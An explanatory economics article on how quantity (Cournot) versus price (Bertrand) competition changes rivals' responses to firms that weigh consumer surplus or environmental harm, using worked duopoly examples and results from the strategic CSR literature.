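# How the mode of competition changes the effect of firms' social concern

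## What is a socially concerned firm, and what is a mode of competition?

When only a few firms sell in a market, what each one earns depends on what the others do. Economists call this an oligopoly, or a duopoly when there are just two firms, and the standard theory assumes that every firm cares only about profit. Many real firms do not fit that assumption. Some are owned by their customers, and others have publicly promised to sell cheaply to people who could not otherwise pay. Such firms behave differently in the market, and their rivals must decide how to respond.

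When a firm that cares about consumers competes with a rival that cares only about money, the rival's response depends on how they compete. If both firms choose how much to produce, the rival cuts its output and leaves more of the market to the concerned firm. If they set prices instead, the rival cuts its price to keep its customers. The firm's concern is the same in both cases, and the products and buyers can be too.

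### Profit plus a share of consumers' gains

The usual way to write down a firm's concern is

V = profit + θ × consumer surplus

The firm maximizes V, which is its profit (revenue minus costs) plus a share θ (theta) of consumer surplus. Consumer surplus is the difference between the most each buyer would have paid and the price, added up over everyone who bought. A firm with θ = 0 cares only about profit, while a firm with θ = 1 values a dollar gained by buyers as much as a dollar of its own profit. *Socially responsible firms and endogenous choice of strategic incentives* (Kopel and Brand, 2012) gives its "socially concerned firm" this objective, and most of Planer-Friedrich's doctoral thesis, *Strategic (Corporate) Social Responsibility* (2020), builds on it.

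In an example from Macmillan's textbook chapter *Consumer Surplus and the Demand Curve*, five people would pay at most $59, $45, $35, $25 and $10 for a used book. At a price of $30, the first three buy one and gain $29, $15 and $5, for a total consumer surplus of $49.

Now suppose (this part is not in the textbook) that a single seller got five copies for free and must charge everyone the same price. A pure profit maximizer charges $35, sells three copies and takes in $105. At $25 it would sell four and take in $100, which is $5 less, but the buyers' surplus would rise by $30, from $34 to $64. A seller that counts more than a sixth of buyers' gains as its own will prefer $25 to $35. One that counts more than five sixths will charge $10 and sell all five copies.

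The same thing happens in bigger markets. When a price falls, the seller loses money on the units it would have sold anyway, but the buyers of those units gain exactly what the seller loses, and a concerned firm counts a share θ of their gain in V. So it sells more, at a lower price. Economists call a move "aggressive" if it lowers the rival's profit, whatever the motive. More output, a lower price and more speed in a race are all aggressive in this sense.

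The surplus in this formula covers every consumer in the market, including those who buy from the rival. Planer-Friedrich treats concern for only the firm's own customers as a separate case.

Concern can also take other forms. A firm may subtract from its profit the harm it does to outsiders, for example by polluting. In a race, it may care who wins if it loses.

The motive behind θ could be ethical or commercial. Planer-Friedrich gives the example of the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, which decided to sell more of its medicines at lower prices in the least developed countries and hoped to gain a competitive advantage. Other firms followed. The motive matters to a rival choosing its response only so far as it helps predict what the firm will do next.

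### Quantities, prices and races

A mode of competition is what firms choose, together with how their choices decide what each of them earns.

In quantity competition, firms choose how much to produce, and the price then settles at the level where buyers will take the whole amount. For example, two strawberry growers might load their trucks before dawn, neither knowing how much the other is bringing. Once they reach the market, their quantities are fixed, and the price has to fall until all the berries sell. Economists call this Cournot competition, after Antoine Cournot, who studied two sellers of spring water.

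In price competition, firms choose prices and then supply whatever customers order. For example, two pizzerias on the same street each post their prices and keep enough dough for a busy night. This mode is called Bertrand competition after Joseph Bertrand, who argued in an 1883 review of Cournot's book that firms set prices, not quantities.

In a race, competitors choose how hard to work rather than a price or a quantity, and the prize goes wholly or mostly to the winner. For example, when two reporters chase the same scoop, working harder raises a reporter's chance of getting the story first, and the one who comes second has little left to print.

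An industry's mode of competition depends on whether firms can still serve extra customers once prices are out. A pizzeria can do this. Price tags alone don't identify the mode, because strawberry growers post prices too, but only after their crop is grown. Kreps and Scheinkman, in *Quantity precommitment and Bertrand competition yield Cournot outcomes*, studied firms that first produce, then see each other's production levels, and then compete in prices. Under mild assumptions about demand, the only equilibrium outcome is the one Cournot's model gives. Bertrand's result requires firms to produce after they receive orders.

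Firms may also be able to choose the mode. In Singh and Vives (1984), *Price and Quantity Competition in a Differentiated Duopoly*, each of two firms commits to its customers on either a price or a quantity. If buyers see the two products as substitutes, each firm does better with the quantity contract, whichever contract the other chooses. But Kopel (2015), in *Price and Quantity Contracts in a Mixed Duopoly with a Socially Concerned Firm*, found that when one firm is socially concerned, equilibria with price contracts and equilibria with quantity contracts might coexist, and the firm's concern may itself change the mode. Most models still hold the mode fixed, because otherwise it would be hard to separate the effect of concern from the effect of switching modes.

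### One set of buyers for both markets

To compare quantities with prices fairly, the buyers have to stay the same. Planer-Friedrich uses a demand system that goes back to Singh and Vives, in which the price of firm i's product is

p_i = 1 − q_i − γq_j

Here q_i is the firm's own output and q_j is the rival's. The units are arbitrary, chosen so that the most anyone would pay for a first unit is 1. Production costs are zero, so profit is price times output.

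γ (gamma) measures how similar the products are. At γ = 1 buyers see no difference between them, and an extra unit from the rival lowers the firm's price as much as an extra unit of its own. At γ = 0 the products are unrelated. Negative values describe products that people use together, like printers and ink, but the interesting cases here lie between 0 and 1.

Suppose a firm sells 0.3 units, its rival sells 0.4, and γ is 0.5. The firm's price is 1 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.5, and its profit is 0.15. If the products were identical, its price would be 0.3.

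Consumer surplus in this system is ½(q_i² + q_j² + 2γq_iq_j), which comes to 0.185 in the example. A firm with θ = 0.5 would add half of that to its profit, for a V of about 0.24. (Anyone checking this against the thesis should know that one line of its appendix drops the ½. The best responses derived there are right.)

### Best responses and which way they slope

A firm's best response is the choice that serves it best, given what its rival does. An equilibrium is a pair of choices in which each firm's choice is a best response to the other's, so neither has a reason to change.

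For a rival that cares only about profit, the best responses come out of the demand system with a line or two of calculus. When firms choose quantities, the rival earns (1 − q_j − γq_i) × q_j, and this is largest at

q_j = (1 − γq_i)/2

When firms choose prices, one first has to turn the demand system around, so that each firm's sales depend on the two prices. The rival's profit is then largest at

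p_j = (1 − γ + γp_i)/2

The first line has a slope of −γ/2 and the second has a slope of +γ/2, even though the buyers and products are the same. If γ is 0.5, a rival competing on quantity cuts its output by a quarter of a unit for every extra unit the firm produces, while a rival competing on price cuts its price by 25 cents for every dollar the firm cuts.

Choices are strategic substitutes when more by one firm makes the other want less, so the best response slopes down, and strategic complements when more by one makes the other want more, so it slopes up. The terms come from *Multimarket Oligopoly* (Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer, 1983), a working paper that became a journal article in 1985. The paper defines them by whether aggressive play by one firm lowers or raises its competitors' marginal profitability, which is the extra profit a competitor would earn from being slightly more aggressive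 itself. In ordinary cases this definition gives the same classification as the slope.

"More" can be misleading when applied to prices, because a higher price is the less aggressive choice. If prices are strategic complements, a firm responds to a rival's price change by moving its own price in the same direction.

The word "substitutes" can also cause confusion because it has two meanings. Two brands of cola are substitutes in the everyday sense, since people buy one or the other, but their prices can be strategic complements. Hattori and Tanaka (2019) distinguish the two meanings in *A differential game analysis of R&D in oligopoly with differentiated goods*. The everyday meaning describes how buyers see the products, while the strategic meaning describes how a firm reacts. They also note that when goods are substitutes, straight-line demand of the kind used here makes outputs strategic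 substitutes and prices strategic complements. Bulow and colleagues already knew that this pairing can fail with other demand curves.

### The rival has to see the concern and believe it

All of this assumes that the rival knows about the firm's social concern, because a rival plans around the output or price it expects from the other firm. If the firm keeps its concern secret, the rival plans for an ordinary profit maximizer and has already made its choice by the time the extra output arrives.

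This is why the models include a stage before the market opens. In Planer-Friedrich's model, each firm publicly commits to its θ by signing a corporate charter or hiring a manager whose preferences are common knowledge. The firms then choose outputs or prices. An owner with a well-known cause could also serve as a commitment. GlaxoSmithKline set up a new operating unit for its low-price strategy and gave it incentives based on volume, the sort of change a competitor can notice.

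The idea that committing publicly to a course of action can be an advantage goes back at least to the economist Thomas Schelling in 1960. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, applied it to managers' pay. They found that owners who compete in quantities reward a manager for extra production by more than it adds to profit, while owners who compete in prices reward the manager by less than it adds. So the direction in which owners want to shift their managers' goals also depends on the mode of competition.

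Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, argued that a contract outsiders never read could not have the same effect if everyone knows that some contract solves the usual problems between owner and manager, and that both have the same preferences over income and effort. The equilibrium outcomes are then the same with a manager as without one. But Katz expected these conditions to fail in most real cases. When they fail, terms that an owner wrote only to motivate a manager or to share risk may also commit the firm as a side effect.

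Koçkesen and Ok (2002) went further with a bargaining example in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*. A proposer can offer a responder either $1 or $5 out of $6 and keep the rest. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder acting alone would accept $1, so the proposer offers $1. Suppose instead that the responder hires an agent who earns a fee only for refusing $1 or accepting $5. A proposer who can read that contract will offer $5, and the responder comes out ahead as long as the agent costs less than $4 in all.

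If the proposer sees the agent but not the contract, there is still an equilibrium in which the responder hires nobody, because the proposer would assume any agent was soft and offer the dollar anyway. Koçkesen and Ok find this belief hard to defend, because a responder would have no reason to pay for an agent who changes nothing. A proposer who recognises this makes the high offer without reading the contract. Similarly, a rival that sees a company appoint a well-known health campaigner as its chief executive may not need to see the bonus scheme.

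The argument relies on the contract staying in force once play has begun, which looks like its weak point when applied to companies. Boards can amend charters and replace managers, often at short notice. A rival that expects a firm to drop its social concern after one bad year has little reason to plan around it. Planer-Friedrich mentions that firms may have to pay to make their commitment believable, for example by obtaining a label or preparing a social responsibility report. Such a report seems like much weaker evidence of commitment than paying a sales force bonuses based on volume.

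### The rival's response is not the firm's profit

A rival's retreat adds to the concerned firm's profit, but the firm also loses profit by moving away from the choice that would have earned it the most against that rival. In Kopel and Brand's quantity-setting duopoly with one concerned firm and one profit maximizer, the concerned firm's profit first rises and then falls as θ increases. Profit can fall without the rival fighting back, because the firm may give up more than it gains from the rival's retreat.

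A firm's profit can also be lower than it hoped because its rival adopts a concern of its own. Planer-Friedrich finds that if both firms in a quantity-setting duopoly choose their θ freely, and their products compete with each other, both choose a positive θ and earn less than if neither had. A firm that really cares about consumers may still not regret its choice, because it aimed to maximize V, and the consumers' share of V has gone up.

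## When firms compete in quantities, why does the rival retreat?

Suppose two firms sell identical products, so γ = 1 and the price is 1 minus their combined output. One firm puts a weight θ on consumer surplus, and its rival cares only about profit. Buyers would take 1 unit in all if the product were free. The rival's best response is to produce half of what the concerned firm leaves of that:

q_rival = (1 − q_concerned)/2

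The concerned firm also counts a share θ of what buyers save when an extra unit lowers the price, so its best response is

q_concerned = (1 − (1 − θ)q_rival)/(2 − θ)

The two equations have only one solution, in which the concerned firm produces (1 + θ)/(3 − θ) and the rival produces (1 − θ)/(3 − θ). The price is also (1 − θ)/(3 − θ), so the concerned firm earns (1 − θ²)/(3 − θ)² and the rival earns (1 − θ)²/(3 − θ)².

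| θ | Concerned firm's output | Rival's output | Price | Concerned firm's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| 1/3 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| 0.6 | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.111 | 0.028 |
| 0.8 | 0.818 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.074 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rival's output falls with each row of the table. The concerned firm's profit peaks at θ = 1/3, and when θ is above 0.6, the firm earns less than it would with no concern.

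### Why the rival leaves crates at home

Suppose the two strawberry growers grow their berries at no cost. Buyers would take 1,200 crates for free and nobody would pay more than $12 a crate, so each extra crate lowers the price by a cent. If both growers care only about money, each brings 400 crates, the price is $4, and each earns $1,600.

Now a cooperative buys one of the farms and counts a third of buyers' gains as its own, and the other grower knows this. Against 400 crates, the cooperative would want to bring 560, and the price would drop to $2.40. The grower's last crates would then not be worth bringing, because each one sells for $2.40 but takes a cent off the price of the other 400, a loss of $4. The grower does best to bring 320 crates against 560. But a cooperative that expects 320 will bring 592, and then the grower should bring 304. If both keep reasoning this way, the cooperative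 ends up bringing 600 crates and the grower 300, at a price of $3. The cooperative earns $1,800 and the grower earns $900.

The grower could refuse to retreat. Bringing the usual 400 crates would push the price down to $2 and earn $800, which is $100 less than retreating. Matching the cooperative's 600 would push the price to zero. Standing firm would hurt the cooperative too, but its truck is already loaded. (The model covers a single market day. A grower who expects to meet the cooperative every week might take a loss now in the hope of scaring it off later.)

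The cooperative's profit rises only because the grower brings fewer crates. If the cooperative brought 600 crates and the grower still brought 400, the price would be $2 and the cooperative would earn $1,200, less than the original $1,600. Because the grower brings 100 fewer crates, the price rises to $3 and the cooperative earns $1,800.

An ordinary grower couldn't get the same result by promising to bring 600 crates. If the other grower believed the promise and brought 300, the first would do better to bring 450 and earn $2,025. Both know this, so the other grower wouldn't believe the promise. The cooperative, however, prefers to bring 600 because it values the lower price more than the $225 it gives up.

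The firms don't have to work this out in advance. In *Static and Dynamic Approaches to Corporate Social Responsibility as a Strategic Tool*, Andaluz and Jarne studied two concerned firms that each move some or all of the way towards their best response to the other's last output. They proved that outputs near the equilibrium return to it. But if managers know only whether a little more output would help, and react to this too strongly, they overshoot and the market may never settle.

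### The advantage of moving first

A grower who reached the market first and unloaded where the other could see would also choose 600 crates, knowing that the other would then bring 300. Economists call this the Stackelberg outcome, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied markets with a leader and a follower. With a weight of 1/3, the concerned firm produces the leader's output even though both firms choose their outputs at the same time. Hamada, in *A Duopoly of Strategic CSR Firms*, finds the same equivalence when a firm that chooses its own weight on consumer surplus competes with a profit maximizer.

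The advantage may be fragile. *Strategic delegation in a sequential model with multiple stages* (2011) cites Bagwell (1994), who showed that a first mover's commitment can lose its effect when the rival observes it with some noise. A rival that has only a rough idea of a firm's θ might therefore retreat less than the table suggests, or not at all.

Kopel and Brand found the rise and fall in profit in their 2012 model, which also let each firm choose whether to hire a manager to set its output. Both firms hired one. When the two firms have similar unit costs, the concerned firm ends up with the larger market share and profit. Fanti and Buccella (2018), in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Managerial Bonus Systems*, explain that letting both firms hire a manager was new, since only the concerned firm could do so in an earlier model by Goering.

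The rival can resist by hiring a manager. In a follow-up paper, *Why Do Socially Concerned Firms Provide Low-powered Incentives to Their Managers?*, Kopel and Brand (2013) let the profit maximizer pay its manager partly on sales revenue, which pushes the manager to produce more. If the other firm has no social concern and pays its manager a fixed salary, the profit maximizer produces the leader's output of 1/2 and the other firm produces 1/4. A concerned firm produces and earns more than the profit maximizer only if its weight on consumer surplus is above about 0.22, and its profit is highest at a weight of 0.479.

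At that weight, the rival produces 0.261 and earns 0.0447, while the concerned firm earns 0.0973. Without the manager, the rival would produce only 0.207. So the sales bonus reduces the retreat, but the rival still produces less than the 1/3 it would produce if neither firm had a concern or a bonus.

### When both firms care

A rival that cares only about profit can also adopt a social concern. When both firms choose θ at the same time in Planer-Friedrich and Marco Sahm's model, each picks about 0.22 (exactly (5 − √17)/4). Each then produces 0.390 and earns 0.086, compared with 0.111 if neither adopted a concern.

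This is a prisoner's dilemma: each side does better by making one choice, whatever the other does, but if both make it, both end up worse off than if neither had. The profits below come from Andaluz and Jarne, with the firm's own profit first and its rival's second. If only one firm cares, it uses its best weight of 1/3. If both care, each uses 0.22.

| | Rival doesn't care | Rival cares |
|---|---|---|
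| Firm doesn't care | 0.111, 0.111 | 0.063, 0.125 |
| Firm cares | 0.125, 0.063 | 0.086, 0.086 |

A firm gains from social concern in both columns. The right-hand column slightly overstates the gain because the rival's weight differs between the two rows. If the rival's weight stays at 0.22, a firm that drops its own concern still does worse, going from 0.086 to 0.079.

Buyers benefit from the dilemma because the price falls from 0.333 to 0.219. Hamada also finds that profits are lower and total welfare is higher when two socially concerned firms compete than when both firms maximize profit.

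When both firms care, each holds back in response to the other, even though both expand. A firm with a weight of 0.22 produces 0.390 against a rival that cares, but would produce 0.438 against one that didn't. Someone who saw only the expansion might conclude that each firm was responding to the other's aggression with more of its own.

The weights follow the same pattern as the outputs, in that a higher weight at one firm lowers the other's most profitable weight. If one firm has weight θ₁, the other's most profitable weight is (1 − θ₁)²/(3 − θ₁), which is 1/3 against a firm with no concern but only 1/6 against a firm with a weight of 1/3. A firm that can commit first chooses 0.479, and its rival then chooses 0.108. The resulting outputs and profits are the same as when Kopel and Brand's profit maximizer resists with a sales bonus, so in this market it makes no difference whether a rival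 commits to extra output through concern for consumers or through its manager's pay.

How much each firm raises output depends on how much it expects its rival to cut back. Andaluz and Jarne compare weights on consumer surplus with bonuses for revenue. A manager on a revenue bonus cuts output by half a unit for each extra unit the other firm produces. A firm with a weight of 0.22 on consumer surplus cuts by only 0.44, because it cares about the total that reaches buyers. This smaller cut leaves the other firm with less to gain from raising output. Each firm earns 0.086 when both use surplus weights, compared with 0.080 when both owners use revenue bonuses.

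Concern for only one's own customers has the opposite effect. A firm with this concern cuts its output by more than half a unit for each unit its rival adds, so the rival has more to gain from expanding. Planer-Friedrich finds that the weights firms place on their own customers are strategic complements, meaning that more concern from one firm leads to more from the other, and that both firms earn less than if they had cared about all consumers. In the example here, the weights rise to 1 and the price falls to zero.

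### More firms, and less similar products

With more firms in the market, each chooses a smaller weight. Planer-Friedrich's formula gives 0.219 for two firms, 0.205 for three, 0.178 for four and 0.154 for five, and the weight approaches zero as the number of firms grows.

The weight each firm puts on social concern shrinks as the number of firms grows because every firm has such a weight, not because rivals retreat less. When only one firm cares and its rivals maximize profit, its most profitable weight rises with their number, from 1/3 against one rival to 2/5 against two. The price depends on the sum of the weights and reaches zero when they add up to 1. Two firms at 0.219 add up to less than half of that, while five firms at 0.154 add up to more than three quarters, which leaves little room for any of them to increase their weight.

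The evidence doesn't fit this prediction well. Planer-Friedrich cites several studies that found more social responsibility in more competitive markets, and suggests that firms there may hope to drive out some of their competitors. That could be right, but at least one of the studies was about charitable giving, which need not increase a firm's output, so that study may not be a good test of the model.

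Less similar products also reduce the weight. For two firms it is 0.219 when the products are identical, 0.080 when γ = 0.5, and zero when they are unrelated. Halving γ cuts the weight by more than half because it weakens the benefit of a retreat in two ways. The rival gives up a quarter of a unit instead of half a unit, and each unit it gives up does only half as much for the concerned firm's price. (If the firms compete in prices, both choose a weight of zero, however similar their products are.)

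### When a retreat becomes an exit

A rival with higher costs may have to leave the market rather than just produce less. Planer-Friedrich gives one of two firms a production cost of c per unit, while the other produces for free. If neither firm cares about consumers, the high-cost firm stays as long as c is below 1/2. If both can choose how much weight to give consumers, it leaves once c reaches 1/3. Below that point, the low-cost firm chooses the larger weight, because extra output costs it less.

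The cost of making a concern believable, such as the price of a label, can stop the second firm from following the first. With equal production costs, caring alone adds 0.014 to a firm's profit. Once the first firm has a weight of 1/3, the second gains only 0.004 by caring too. If the label costs more than 0.004 and less than 0.014, there is an equilibrium in which one firm pays for it and the other only cuts its output. This may help explain why some markets have only one concerned firm.

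Fixed costs of production can have a larger effect. Suppose, as in an example from Planer-Friedrich, that each firm must pay 0.035 to operate. Without social concern, four firms can each earn 0.040 before that cost, so all four survive, but a fifth would not. If all the firms choose their weights to maximize profit, even three would earn slightly less than 0.034 each, so only two can stay. Total output drops from 0.80 to 0.78, and buyers pay more than they would if no firm cared about them. Society as a whole is still better off once the saved fixed costs are counted, but the gain goes to the owners of the two surviving firms.

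A monopolist can use the weight to deter entry. With no rival output to reduce, it would normally choose θ = 0, produce 1/2 and earn 0.25. But suppose another firm could enter at a cost of 0.05. If the incumbent commits to a weight of about 0.44, the entrant can expect to earn only 0.05 before the entry cost, even with its own best weight, so it gains nothing by entering and stays out. The incumbent then produces 0.64 and earns 0.23, more than twice the 0.097 it could earn by letting the entrant in.

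Keeping the entrant out is worthwhile for the incumbent unless entry is almost free, costing less than about 0.0034. If entry costs more than 0.125, the entrant stays out anyway, and the incumbent can go back to caring only about profit.

Buyers may gain or lose when the incumbent keeps the entrant out. At an entry cost of 0.05, they get 0.64 units, slightly less than the 0.67 that two ordinary profit maximizers would supply. If entry costs less than about 0.042, the incumbent must commit to so much output to deter the entrant that buyers do better with one firm than with two.

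## When firms compete in prices, why does the rival cut its price too?

A pizzeria whose neighbour starts selling cheaply does best to cut its own price, whereas a strawberry grower who expects a cooperative to bring a full truck to market does best to bring fewer crates.

Suppose each of the two pizzerias sells 180 pizzas a night, minus 12 for every dollar of its own price, plus 6 for every dollar of the other's. Pizzas cost nothing to make. If both owners care only about money, each charges $10, sells 120 pizzas and takes in $1,200. Neither gains from a small discount, because each dollar off would sell 12 more pizzas at less than $10 each but lose a dollar on each of the 120 it already sells.

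Now suppose a cooperative with a weight of 0.32 on buyers' gains takes over one pizzeria and charges $8. At $10, the other pizzeria sells only 108 pizzas. Each dollar off its price would still bring in about $120 but would cost only $108, because fewer regulars would get the discount. So the owner cuts the price to $9.50, where the gain and the cost balance again. The cooperative's best price against $9.50 is still $8, so neither pizzeria has a reason to change its price.

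At $8, the cooperative would have taken in $1,152 if its neighbour had stayed at $10. The neighbour's cut reduces this to $1,128. The rival's response therefore lowers the cooperative's takings further, whereas in the strawberry market it raised them.

The neighbour gains only $3 by responding, earning $1,083 at $9.50 instead of $1,080 at $10. The cost of printing new menus might be enough to stop it, so a small price cut by a concerned firm may get no response for a while.

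### The same buyers under both modes

The pizzerias' customers follow the demand system from the first section with γ = 0.5, converted into dollars and pizzas. In the original units, the concerned firm sells

q₁ = ⅔ × (1 − 2p₁ + p₂)

A slight price increase takes from the firm's q₁ buyers exactly what it brings in, so a firm with weight θ values it at only (1 − θ)q₁. Against this it loses sales worth 4/3 × p₁. Setting the two equal gives its best response:

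p₁ = (1 − θ)(1 + p₂) / (2(2 − θ))

The rival's best response is still the one from the first section, which is p₂ = (1 + p₁)/4 when γ = 0.5. Concern lowers the first firm's price at every price the rival might charge, and the rival responds by cutting its own price a quarter as much.

The table gives one firm a weight of 0.1 and compares the result with two ordinary firms, for the same buyers and products.

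| | Quantities, no concern | Quantities, θ = 0.1 | Prices, no concern | Prices, θ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned firm's price | 0.400 | 0.371 | 0.333 | 0.315 |
| Concerned firm's sales | 0.400 | 0.434 | 0.444 | 0.466 |
| Rival's price | 0.400 | 0.392 | 0.333 | 0.329 |
| Rival's sales | 0.400 | 0.392 | 0.444 | 0.438 |
| Concerned firm's profit | 0.1600 | 0.1607 | 0.1481 | 0.1467 |
| Rival's profit | 0.1600 | 0.1534 | 0.1481 | 0.1440 |

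The concerned firm earns slightly more than before if the firms compete in quantities and slightly less if they compete in prices, while the rival earns less in both cases.

The rival's price and sales both fall whether firms compete in prices or in quantities. Its lower sales could therefore be mistaken for a retreat under price competition, and its lower price for fighting back under quantity competition.

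To tell a retreat from an escalation, we need to know what would have happened if the rival had not changed its output or price. In quantity competition, a rival that kept producing 0.400 would have seen its price drop to 0.383, so it sells less to recover half of that drop. In price competition, a rival that kept its price at 0.333 would have seen its sales drop to 0.432, so it lowers its price to win back half of the lost customers. The rival's response hurts the concerned firm because some of those customers come from it. This test is hard to apply in practice because market data rarely include what would have happened otherwise.

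### Why a price-setting firm chooses no concern

Firms that compete in quantities may adopt a social concern just to make money, but firms that compete in prices have no such reason. Planer-Friedrich and Sahm model two price-setting firms that choose how much weight to give the concern before they set prices. They prove that a firm's profit falls as its own weight rises, whatever the other firm's weight and however similar the products, so both firms choose a weight of zero.

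Even a very small weight lowers the firm's profit, because the rival responds by cutting its price, and any cut, however small, takes sales from the firm. If the rival's price stayed the same, a firm at its most profitable price would lose almost nothing by charging a cent less. At a weight of 0.1, the rival's response accounts for about two thirds of the concerned firm's lost profit. At the cooperative pizzeria's weight of 0.32, it accounts for only a third, because the firm's own price is far from the most profitable one.

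A firm would choose a negative weight if it could. With γ = 0.5, the most profitable weight against an ordinary rival is −1/7, which means treating a dollar gained by buyers as a loss of about 14 cents. The firm would charge 0.357, and the rival would raise its price to 0.339. In Fershtman and Judd's model, the owners of price-setting firms do something similar when they reward managers for selling less.

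A cooperative or a charity might still keep a positive weight for other reasons, even if this lowers its profit, and its rival would then cut its price as described. The result rules out a firm that adopts the concern to profit from changing its rival's behaviour.

Planer-Friedrich notes that price-setting firms also reject social concern when they can't choose its weight freely and must pick either none or one fixed level. Two quantity-setting firms, by contrast, both accept the fixed level if it is modest and their products compete closely.

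That leaves price-setting firms with the worst of the three outcomes for society as a whole. With γ = 0.5, profits and consumer surplus add up to 0.593 when neither firm cares, 0.598 when one has a weight of 0.1, and 0.602 when both do. The ranking is the same for quantity-setting firms, but they may reach the best outcome, where both firms care, without outside help.

In this example, price competition is better for society than quantity competition even when firms can choose to care. Two quantity-setting firms that choose their own weights settle on 0.08 each, and the total gain is 0.575. Two price-setting firms with no concern achieve a total gain of 0.593, because price competition already pushes prices lower. A fixed level of concern doesn't change this. At the highest level that both quantity-setting firms would accept, about 0.145, each produces 0.438 units, less than the 0.444 that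 each unconcerned price-setting firm sells.

### When the firm worries about harm instead

Concern for consumers makes a firm charge less. Concern about pollution usually makes it charge more, and this reverses the rival's response.

Suppose one firm counts a harm of 0.05 for every unit it sells, or $1.50 a pizza, perhaps for the exhaust from its delivery scooters. It doesn't pay for this harm, but it sets its price as if it did. Its best response becomes p₁ = (1.1 + p₂)/4. The firm then charges 0.36 and the rival charges 0.34, up from 0.333 each.

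Both firms earn more. The concerned firm's profit rises from 0.1481 to 0.1488, and its rival's rises to 0.1541. The rival gains more because it raises its price by less and takes some of the concerned firm's customers.

The concerned firm benefits only slightly. Its profit peaks when it counts a harm of about 0.045, and above about 0.09 it would earn more by ignoring the harm.

In quantity competition, the same concern lowers the firm's profit from 0.1600 to 0.1580. The firm cuts its output to 0.373, and the rival increases its own from 0.400 to 0.407. The rival's profit rises to 0.1654.

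*Strategic vs. altruistic Corporate Social Responsibility* (Borsenberger, Cremer and colleagues, 2025) finds the same pattern in a model where firms choose quantities and how cleanly to produce. Each firm earns 84.71 when neither counts the harm from emissions. If one firm counts 30% of that harm, its profit falls to 83.11 and its rival's rises to 88.30. In a version where the damage from extra emissions grows steeply, the concerned firm stops producing and its rival earns 132.36 as a monopolist. Total emissions still fall from 90 to 56, but only because the monopolist sells so little.

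The price increase also depends on which harm the firm counts, and the example above includes only harm from the firm's own sales. When a pizzeria raises its price by a dollar, it loses 12 customers and its neighbour gains 6. If the neighbour's scooters are just as dirty, the neighbour now causes half of the harm the pizzeria avoids. A firm that counts all the harm in the market would therefore raise its price by half as much, to 0.347, and the rival would charge 0.337.

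### Environmental pledges under both modes

A firm can commit to its social concern before prices are set, for example by pledging to cut its emissions. The energy company NRG pledged to cut its emissions by half by 2030 and by 90% by 2050.

*Noncooperative and Cooperative Environmental Corporate Social Responsibility* (Hirose, Lee and Matsumura, 2020) studies two firms that can each promise to keep their total emissions under a cap. A firm that would exceed its cap has to pay to clean up the excess, so each extra sale costs it more. In quantity competition, neither firm makes a binding promise on its own, because its rival would expand. In price competition, both firms make one, because the first bit of cleaning up costs almost nothing, while the rival's higher price brings in profit straight away.

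The two firms might also agree on a cap through an industry association. Hirose and colleagues found that the association would choose a binding cap in both modes of competition, and that in price competition this cap would be stricter than the one the firms would choose alone. A shared cap stops the firms from undercutting each other or producing so much that prices fall. Society may still gain if emissions do serious damage, but if they do little, a green pledge can work much like a price-fixing agreement, at customers' expense.

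Pledges on emissions per unit have a weaker effect, because a firm that sells more may also emit more. Even price-setting firms may choose not to make them. Hirose and colleagues found that, in their price-setting example, making no pledges is always an equilibrium, though a second equilibrium with pledges appears if the products are similar enough.

The order of moves can matter too. In *Profitable Strategic Environmental Corporate Social Responsibility* (Hirose, Lee and Matsumura, 2015), one firm sets its price before the other. Only the follower adopts an environmental concern, and both firms earn more. This makes sense because the leader can set a high price and let the follower react, while the follower needs another way to convince the leader that it won't undercut.

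A government that taxes emissions may also respond to firms' choices. Xu, Chen and Lee (2021), in *Emission tax and strategic environmental corporate social responsibility in a Cournot–Bertrand comparison*, used the same demand system as the examples here. If the government sets the tax before firms commit to a level of environmental concern, quantity-setting firms choose none and price-setting firms choose a positive level. If the firms commit first, quantity-setting firms choose more concern than price-setting firms. A firm that commits early can influence both the tax and its rival, so a green pledge under quantity competition doesn't prove that the owners care about the environment.

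The reversal also occurs when one firm is state-owned. Xu, Zhao and Lee (2025), in *Endogenous choice of environmental corporate social responsibility in a mixed duopoly*, found that the private firm's owner gives its manager a positive environmental incentive when the firms compete in prices, but a negative one, in effect a reward for doing damage, when they compete in quantities.

The pattern changes in two other models. *Common ownership and green managerial delegation contract in a vertically related market* (Zhang and Lee, 2026) adds a supplier that sells both firms an input, and investors who own shares in both firms. In this model, price-setting firms always adopt environmental concern, and quantity-setting firms do too if the shared ownership is large enough or their products are different enough. Their concern can make the input cheaper, which gives them a reason to adopt it apart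 from influencing the rival.

Xing and Lee (2023), in *The Strategic Adoption of Environmental Corporate Social Responsibility with Network Externalities*, studied price-setting firms whose products, like messaging apps, become more useful as more people use them. A firm that loses customers loses their sales, and its product also becomes less useful to the customers who remain. In one simulation with similar products, both firms chose environmental concern when this network effect was weak, but ignoring the environment became the better choice for each once the effect was even moderately strong.

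All of these studies except the one by Borsenberger and colleagues share an author, Sang-Ho Lee, and build on closely related models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent studies would be. But the basic mechanism follows from the best responses above and doesn't depend on these studies. Hirose and colleagues also proved their result on emission caps for a broad class of demand curves.

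### Customers who pay more for responsible goods

The analysis so far assumes that customers care only about price and product. Planer-Friedrich points out that the zero-concern result depends on this assumption. If customers prefer to buy from a responsible firm, a firm that competes in prices may profit from social concern.

Suppose everyone will pay a little more for pizza from the pizzeria with a weight of 0.1 because of its reputation. Only about ten cents more per pizza is enough to restore the profit it made without the concern.

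The rival cuts its price because customers now regard its pizza as the worse of the two. If customers would pay $1.50 more for the concerned pizzeria's pizza, that pizzeria charges $10.10 and the rival lowers its price from $10 to $9.65. The concerned pizzeria profits from its customers' loyalty, but it would profit more if the rival stayed at $10.

The rival may raise its price instead if only some customers care about the other firm's social concern. The firms then appeal to different people, so the rival has less to gain by cutting its price. In the demand system, this would mean a lower γ. If the concern reduced γ from 0.5 to 0.4, the rival would raise its price from 0.333 to 0.371, even against a firm with a weight of 0.1. To predict the rival's response, one would therefore want to know whether the firm's reputation attracts everybody a little or a few people a lot.

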